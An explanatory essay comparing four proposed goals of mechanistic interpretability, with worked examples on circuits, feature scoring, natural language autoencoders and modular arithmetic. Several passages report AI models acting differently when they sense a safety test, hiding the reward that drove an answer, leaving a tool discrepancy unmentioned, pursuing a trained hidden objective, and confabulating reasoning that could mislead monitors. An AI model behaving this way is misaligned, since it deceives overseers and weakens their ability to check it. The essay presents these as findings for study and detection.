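# What mechanistic interpretability is for: legibility, scientific understanding, capability enhancement and debuggability compared

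## Four proposed goals for mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain what the network does. Its researchers share many methods and much of their vocabulary, but they disagree about what the work should achieve. The four proposed goals are legibility, meaning explanations that people can understand; scientific knowledge of how networks compute; stronger models; and debuggability, which is roughly the ability to find a fault, repair it and prove that the repair holds.

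### What a trained network is, and how researchers study it

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, or weights. Its developers choose the architecture, the training data and a measure of error. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error. For a language model, this is the error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Nobody writes a rule for choosing between two names at the end of a sentence. If the trained model chooses correctly, it acquired the procedure in training, and the procedure exists only as weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise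 distinguish the training process, which developers design, from the capabilities it produces.

Tests of a model's answers cannot show how it reaches them. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically on a test even if one uses a method that carries over to new inputs and the other uses a brittle shortcut. Researchers can look inside a network more easily than a brain because they can read and change every number in it.

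Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + the sum of all attention and MLP outputs from layers 1 to L,

where h(0) is the initial encoding of the token. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, the logit, for every possible next token. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the intermediate values, or activations, change with each input. Since the components write by addition, a researcher can ask how much each of them contributed to a given logit.

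The least invasive method is to record activations and look at them, for instance to see which earlier words an attention head draws on. A probe goes a step further: it is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as the grammatical role of a word, from the activations. A probe that works shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it, and for that researchers have to intervene. In ablation they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with an average, and see what changes. In activation patching they replace an internal activation with the one from another input, and measure

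effect = score in the normal run − score in the patched run,

where the score might be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting one, in order to change the model's behaviour.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations. Some early work looked for features in single neurons, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often look for directions in activation space instead. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The idea that features are directions is a working hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to it.

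### A worked example: choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes unfinished sentences. One sentence mentions Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, presumably lower because it counts any word other than the right name as an error.

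A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one computation. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three "name mover" heads attend less to John. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. To check the copying, the researchers used the weights to compute what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples for the name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

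The S-inhibition heads transmit two signals: which name is repeated, and where that name first appears in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by using sentences that preserved one signal and reversed the other. Both signals had an effect, and the effect of position was larger.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Wang and colleagues measured it by ablating every attention head outside the circuit. They replaced each head's output with its average rather than zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the head's usual output. With only the circuit's heads working normally, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

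That explanation is incomplete. When the researchers ablated all three name movers in the full model, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. A simpler circuit without these backups came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, but further ablations easily showed that it was incomplete. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest test, a search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the model differently. For some sets, the effects differed by as much as 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56. A circuit can therefore match a model's average performance and still leave out some of the parts and interactions that produce the behaviour.

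### Four goals, one finding

Suppose, then, that a researcher reports: "this attention head copies names." What one would want to know next depends on the goal.

| Goal | What the research should deliver | What to ask about the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Explanations that people can understand | Can a person follow the account and see from it why the model wrote "Mary"? |
| Scientific understanding | Tested knowledge of how networks compute | Does the head copy names in other kinds of text, and do other models have heads like it? |
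| Capability enhancement | Stronger models | Can a developer use the finding to make a model more accurate, or cheaper to run? |
| Debuggability | The ability to trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism predictably, and certify the result on a bounded domain | When the model picks the wrong name, is this head responsible, and what would altering it do to every input in a stated set? |

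A bounded domain is a precisely specified set of inputs, and certification is a proof that a claim holds for every input in that set. An average over sampled sentences, like the 87% above, is not such a proof.

The backup heads show how much the answers can differ. A reader who wants to know why the model wrote "Mary" hardly needs to know about them. A scientist would consider them a discovery, which is how Wang and colleagues present them. An engineer who deleted three heads to stop the copying would find the behaviour almost unchanged, because the backup heads would take over.

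Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict the model's errors. The circuit depends on repetition, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice. In one, John and Mary go to the store, an added sentence says that Mary had a good day, and the text stops just before naming the person to whom John gives a bottle of milk. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences and 0.4% in a control version where the added sentence repeated John instead. The prediction succeeded, though the researchers concede that someone could have found such passages without knowing the circuit. They also say that they do not fully understand what happens inside the model when it makes these errors, which a debugger would need to know. The experiment did not make GPT-2 small any better at the task.

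Neel Somani proposed this division into four goals in a January 2026 post. He calls a goal a "telos", Greek for an end or purpose, and argues that the field should adopt debuggability. Somani founded Eclipse Labs and was previously a quantitative researcher at Citadel, according to NetNewsLedger's *Why Researchers Are Divided on Neel Somani’s Mechanistic Interpretability Framework*. He is not Neel Nanda, who describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his own team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. Somani thinks pragmatic and ambitious researchers still disagree because the field has no agreed goal.

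Somani's post is one researcher's argument, and it drew little attention. The NetNewsLedger headline describes researchers as divided, but the article quotes none. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from many laboratories and universities, list a different set of scientific and engineering goals. Somani's four-way division is still useful for comparison because it separates purposes that a single project often mixes.

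### Goals, methods and research programmes

A goal is easy to confuse with the methods that serve it, but one method can serve several goals. Activation patching follows the same procedure whether researchers use it to help write a readable explanation, test a hypothesis about attention heads, or trace a fault. Sharkey and colleagues list the field's goals separately from its methods. They describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Researchers can do all of this without having decided what the result is for.

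A research programme is broader than either. Barez and colleagues call it an orientation, which they define as "a coherent research programme defined by its goals, assumptions, and trade-offs". Two groups that both want future AI systems to be safe may still choose different approaches because they make different assumptions about how much understanding safety requires and how much is achievable. The survey sorts the field into six orientations, which do not match Somani's four goals.

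Pragmatic interpretability uses proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can measure yet. Its researchers will use any method that helps, including plain prompting. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces a shift towards this approach. As an example, Barez and colleagues cite work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Researchers found a steering direction that suppressed this awareness, which let them see how the model behaved without it. This comes close to debugging, because they changed a troublesome behaviour by acting on the model's internals. But they did not fully explain the mechanism, and a steering result of this sort does not certify anything about the model.

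Ambitious interpretability seeks a complete causal account of a model's computation. Such an account would provide scientific understanding, but its supporters want it for an engineering purpose, which is to rule out hidden failures.

Two of the programmes focus on training. Researchers in developmental interpretability want to explain how representations and abilities form. One of their tools is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's effective complexity, which they use to detect transitions between stages. Of the six programmes, this one fits most neatly under a single goal, scientific understanding. "Interpretability across time" covers much of the same ground, but its researchers want to forecast unwanted behaviour and prevent it, for example by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Somani's scheme has no obvious place for prevention, because debuggability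 starts from a failure that has already occurred.

In introspective interpretability, the model explains its own reasoning. Anyone can ask for such an explanation in an ordinary chat, so it is about as accessible as an explanation can be. But a legible explanation isn't necessarily faithful. A model can give a fluent account of its reasoning that has little to do with the computation, so Barez and colleagues want independent checks, such as ablating the feature that the model claims to have used.

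Automated interpretability hardly has a goal of its own, since its output could serve a scientist or an engineer equally well. In a typical pipeline, a sparse autoencoder extracts features and a language model proposes a description of each one. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the description's score is the correlation between those predictions and the real activations.

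Barez and colleagues add that the orientations are not mutually exclusive. A simple probe that gives early warning of trouble during a training run belongs to both the pragmatic programme and interpretability across time. None of the six orientations aims to make models more capable, probably because the survey covers interpretability for AI safety. The absence of that goal from the survey is weak evidence of how many researchers elsewhere pursue it.

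## Legibility as a goal

As a goal for research, legibility needs a second condition besides being easy to understand, because a person can follow an account without trouble and still have no idea what the model will do next. Success here therefore means an explanation that its intended reader can understand and can use to predict the model. A simple measure of the predictive part is

gain = accuracy of the reader's predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it.

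Suppose a reader learns that GPT-2 small picks whichever name has appeared only once. She can then predict, as Wang and colleagues did, that the model is likely to make mistakes when both names appear twice, and she can test that prediction. An explanation that doesn't change how accurate her predictions are has a gain of zero, however clear it is.

### Legible to whom?

The demand for intelligible models is older than research on transformers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that researchers were using "interpretability" to mean several different things. Some wanted a model simple enough for a person to follow. Others were content with an explanation produced after the fact, which Lipton warned could be plausible but misleading. A year later, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined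 interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a person can understand. They also proposed ways of testing it on people, such as showing someone an input and an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output, which is roughly the test in the formula above.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name their audience, because readers differ in what they need from an explanation and what they can do with it. A developer can change the model, so an account of its mechanism may be useful. A clinician has to justify a diagnosis and needs to know which features of the case it rests on. A map of the pixels that influenced the output does not tell a radiologist whether the diagnosis depends on anything clinically relevant. A policymaker wants a summary of how fair or compliant the whole system is. Even developers often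 get too little detail. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a finding that two layers "interact together", which is little help in debugging.

An auditor examining a model before release may have thousands of words of transcript and only a vague suspicion, so she first needs something she can read that suggests where to look. The account of GPT-2's name movers is legible to a researcher who knows what an attention head is, but it would be of little use to the auditor and of none to the radiologist.

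### How researchers score explanations automatically

Most explanations of features are scored before their intended readers see them. A sparse autoencoder often yields tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to describe by hand, so a language model writes the descriptions. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023, first for single neurons in GPT-2. They ran GPT-2 over a large body of text, collected passages that strongly activated a neuron, and gave these passages and their activation values to a language model, which wrote a description. Another model, given the description but not the values, then predicted the activation at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

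Take an invented feature with the description "cities in Texas", and a passage of five tokens:

| Token | We | flew | to | Dallas | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2. To get the correlation, one multiplies each token's two deviations from the average and adds up the products, which comes to 60. One then divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, 46 and 80:

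r = 60 / √(46 × 80) ≈ 0.99.

A score of 0.99 is excellent, since the maximum is 1. But the description "names of places" would have produced the same predictions and the same score, and only another passage, perhaps one about Paris, could separate the two descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this problem. The score cannot distinguish a description of what a feature does from a description of something that merely accompanies it, and a description that scores well may fail on different data.

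A worse problem is that a reader could know when the feature is active and still learn nothing about why the model behaved as it did. Suppose the feature adds a·d to the model's activation vector, where a is the feature's activation and d its direction. A later component that reads the vector through weights w receives a(w·d) from the feature. If w·d = 0 for every later component, the feature contributes 8 × 0 = 0 at "Dallas", and ablating it doesn't change the output (leaving aside the rescaling step). The correlation is still 0.99, because neither row of the table depends on what the model does with the feature.

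Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of computation, and later pipelines often use fuzzing, which takes less. The pipeline marks certain tokens in a passage, and a language model judges from the description whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Like predicting every token's value, fuzzing compares descriptions only with activations.

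### Interpretability illusions

Researchers had found convincing but wrong descriptions before they automated the work of describing neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer from Google. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset could share an obvious pattern, as if the neuron encoded one simple concept, but its top sentences from another dataset suggested a different concept. Directions that combined several neurons produced the same illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of the sentences possible in English. They recommended testing a description on more than one dataset.

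Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried something more drastic and took the learning out of the network. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random counterpart:

- a network in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, replaced every weight matrix;
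- a network randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained vectors that encode tokens at the input and output;
- Pythia as it was before its first training step.

As a control, the researchers also ran the trained model on a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens of text, sampled 100 features from each one, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe the features, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

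For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider for the smallest models, where the randomised networks scored relatively low. Feature descriptions from a network that has learned nothing about language can therefore score about as well as those from a trained network.

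In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network, one feature was active on the token "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and sports shoes. It evidently tracked a string of letters, but the model-generated description listed nouns for "people who train others", along with units of measurement and abbreviations. Someone who read only that description would wrongly conclude that the untrained network had learned the concept of a person who trains others.

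One possible reason that random weights produce something describable is that the structure is already in the input. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z lists many possible properties of the text, only a few of which are present at once, and D assigns each property a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions, but the same few properties are still present, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks add sparse structure of their own, and their small simulations give some support to both explanations.

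The random networks' features were less rich than the trained networks'. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in randomised ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. The average score does not show this difference. The experiment undermines the use of a high average score as evidence that the descriptions concern something the model learned. Heap and colleagues propose using a randomised network as a routine baseline, which seems hard to argue with. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They tested a single model family, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores did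 separate trained networks from random ones.

### Putting activations into words

A short label for a feature is a modest kind of explanation. Since then, researchers have trained language models to write whole paragraphs about an activation. The best-known method is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes in an activation where it would normally take in a word, and writes a description. The reconstructor reads the description and tries to recover the activation from it. Training reduces the average squared distance

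L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. To report quality, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − L/V, where V is the error one would make by always guessing the mean activation. For three Claude models, the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text. Gibberish would satisfy it if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To get English, the researchers first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to that style, but the quality of the writing still declined steadily.

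Anthropic says in *natural language autoencoders*, a page for a general audience, that it considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that this tests only identification. A library's shelf mark can identify a book without describing its contents. Similarly, a description may contain enough information to recover an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

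Šekrst and Geld prefer intervention as the standard. Their example is an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature, the swap would probably have failed. Šekrst and Geld add that even this test has a weakness, because the features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate Claude. They also note that tracing such a path takes a lot of human effort for each prompt.

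Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran interventions too. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbaliser's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the text so that the rabbit became a mouse and the carrots became cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results:

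new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text)

and α sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at another layer.

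Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt includes a formula that rewards even ones, and the model almost always gives an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbaliser's text and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common than they did under a random steering vector, although the edit did not say that odd numbers were the better choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but argue that it might equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards a certain output, either of which would respond to the steering in the same way. The even-number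 behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt and apparently does not occur on Anthropic's public interface.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answer the question from the activation. Its training data come from conversations in which an earlier instruction supplies the right answer. Training therefore checks the oracle's answers against known facts about the text, and any causal test has to come afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that scores shifted by up to 10% when they reworded the question. The question can also act as a hint. If someone asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may guess a plausible answer without relying on the activation. The verbaliser has no question to guess from.

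### Where the words go wrong

These systems confabulate, producing fluent claims with no basis in the activation or the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one verbaliser output the name of a specific source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

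A reader can check these claims against the passage, but she can't do that with a claim about the model, such as the verbaliser's statement that the model considers its situation a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such statements at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if they found even one. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own output. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This is decent evidence that the text tracks something real. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation which merely encoded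 artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would have changed in the same way, and none of the three manipulations rules that out.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the confabulation in experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They added a reward for claims that a language-model judge could verify and a penalty for those it could refute. Fifty further rounds of training with this reward made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Such descriptions can avoid false claims, but they give the reader little useful information.

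They also found that Qwen3-8B could usually judge a writer's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a book more accurately from the verbaliser's text than from the document itself, so the descriptions do bring out information that the model has but fails to report. But some useful content disappeared with longer training. Descriptions of the model's unwritten work on maths problems became less likely to name a plausible technique after an early peak, even as the reconstructions continued to improve. These measurements show the gap between identification and explanation that worries Šekrst and Geld.

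Bazzani and Mossing also cite a result by Adam Karvonen and colleagues that is closer to legibility's original definition of success. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, could predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The methods did no better than a baseline given only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances.

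Models confabulate about themselves in ordinary conversation as well. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Their analysis of its internals suggested that one pathway had instead estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model had presumably learned the explanation from human texts and the arithmetic from practice at predicting text, with nothing to make the two agree.

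A self-report can also leave out the decisive cause. Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who wanted odd ones and never mentioned the reward, although it always gave an odd number when there was no reward formula. In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend working in this order, using readable text to generate hypotheses quickly and then slower causal methods to test them.

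### A story without a handle

Advocates of debuggability object that a coherent explanation of a model does not let anyone control it. The explanation may fail when someone intervenes on the model, and even a true one may not show how to change the model's behaviour. Similarly, the blogger yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that natural language autoencoders fail to provide understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. They may also fail at safety monitoring, because the verbaliser may invent the reasoning that an overseer is watching for.

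Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both weaknesses, but their audits show that readable text can still be useful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's text referred to Russian long before the switch. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In a separate experiment, they gave automated auditors a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could uncover the objective without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In both cases the text provided a lead, and the researchers confirmed the Russian hypothesis by checking the training data.

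Some interpretability work is for people who will never repair a model. A doctor has to decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis. Someone refused a loan may want to contest the decision, and for that she needs a reason she can dispute. If the stated reason is her income, she can show that the bank has the wrong figure. Neither an edit to the model's weights nor a million-line proof would give her such a reason. Oversight also requires reasons that people can assess, because those accountable for a system must be able to judge what its developers tell them.

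This reply establishes only that legibility is necessary for certain purposes, and its supporters sometimes want a stronger conclusion. A reader who cannot check an explanation is worse off with a convincing false one than with none. Šekrst and Geld fear that regulators who have heard that a verbaliser reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat its text as reliable evidence, and will conclude that a danger is absent if the text doesn't mention it. Such readers need the causal test more than researchers do, because they are less able to notice when an account is wrong. The bank can easily run a basic version of this test on the loan decision by changing only the income on the application and seeing whether the decision changes.

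## Scientific understanding as a goal

Research aimed at scientific understanding succeeds when it produces a causal account of a computation that holds up under intervention, predicts untried cases, and generalises to other models. The account must be true of the network, but it can be too technical for most people to understand, which would make it little use to someone contesting a loan decision. The account of the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small partly meets these criteria, since Wang and colleagues used it to predict some of the model's errors. But it failed their hardest ablation test, and work on one model cannot show how widely an account holds.

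### What makes an explanation mechanistic

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network itself, excluding surrounding software such as the tools and sampling method that turn its outputs into a chatbot's replies. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist rather than to fictions that predict well. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces each step from input to output without gaps. This excludes correlations, such as ice cream sales rising with the temperature, and statements of purpose, such as the heart existing to pump blood. An explanation is falsifiable if some experiment could show it to be wrong.

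Many faithfulness scores, including the 87% for the name circuit, compare only the model's final performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and ask for something stricter, explanatory faithfulness. Let xᵢ be the model's activations at layer i and sᵢ the activations that the explanation implies. The explanation is faithful on a set of inputs to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i.

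A network that has memorised a table of sums and one that adds the numbers may give the same output for every input. If they do, researchers can tell them apart only by examining their intermediate steps.

Intelligibility, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader. A printout of all of a network's weights and activations is perfectly faithful but explains nothing to a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the reader's purpose determines how precise an explanation must be, since a safety guarantee requires more precision than rough steering does. They also connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation exploits a regularity and is therefore shorter than the observations it accounts for. Brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is also shorter than the data it encodes but does not explain that data.

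### Adding numbers on a circle

One of the most complete accounts of a trained network concerns a task of no practical use. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training, and the researchers tested it on the rest. They found that it places each number on a circle and adds the angles:

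1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113 is a frequency, and the network uses five of them, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these values according to two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
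   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c equals a + b modulo 113. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets cos(2π × 112/113) ≈ 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full turn. At the other four frequencies, that wrong answer gets −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five frequencies counted equally, it would total about 1.4 and the right answer 5.

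Several kinds of evidence support the account. When the researchers rewrote the embedding weights as a sum of waves, only six frequencies had appreciable size, and the later layers used five of those. The matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the network's activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 behave much like a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

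The researchers then replaced those 433 neurons with their polynomials, which raised the loss, the measure of error used in training, by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the network did worse than random guessing. The version with only those five frequencies outperforms the original network, so the original must be doing something that the account leaves out. But both losses are below one millionth, so the omission hardly matters.

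The account also explained a puzzle about training. The network memorised its training pairs early, but its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies from the start. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss with only those frequencies present began to fall, and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed rose, though accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. The network was building the mechanism gradually, and its accuracy jumped later, as it lost the memorised answers. The researchers still could not predict when such a jump would occur, and the analysis took a lot of manual work for a network with only one task.

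Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in other models with different primes, numbers of layers and amounts of training data. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task. According to its title, a single abstract algorithm underlies these circuits.

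Multiplication seemed harder to understand, because the networks appeared to need nearly every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this apparent complexity was an artefact of the analysis. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the analyst relabels the numbers by their exponents, the embedding again uses only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to reduce multiplication to addition. This fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that every interpretation depends on the theory its author brings to it, since researchers who had assumed the wrong kind of frequency saw a different and much less intelligible algorithm.

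### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the same depth of understanding for language models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that artificial general intelligence will probably look very different from today's models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that will outlast those models. A safety technique that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Gao compares it to broken software that someone got running by toggling settings. Researchers who know why a technique works have a better chance of noticing which changes to a model would defeat it. They could also distinguish between hypotheses that a model's behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming. Gao likens this to using a debugger.

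Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. One measure is feature quality. To test it, a researcher explains when a feature is active, simulates its activations from the explanation, and replaces the real activations in the model with the simulated ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. This test is stricter than the correlation scores described earlier because the model has to run on the simulated values. But any explanation of a feature the model doesn't use would pass, so the researcher also has to check that removing the feature makes the model perform worse.

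The other measure is circuit faithfulness, ideally tested by causal scrubbing. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If an attention head signals only the position where the repeated name first appears, then its activation from any other sentence with the name in that position should work equally well. The researcher makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and measures how far performance falls. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics the field can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

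### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao's main evidence of progress comes from his own team at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many components. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

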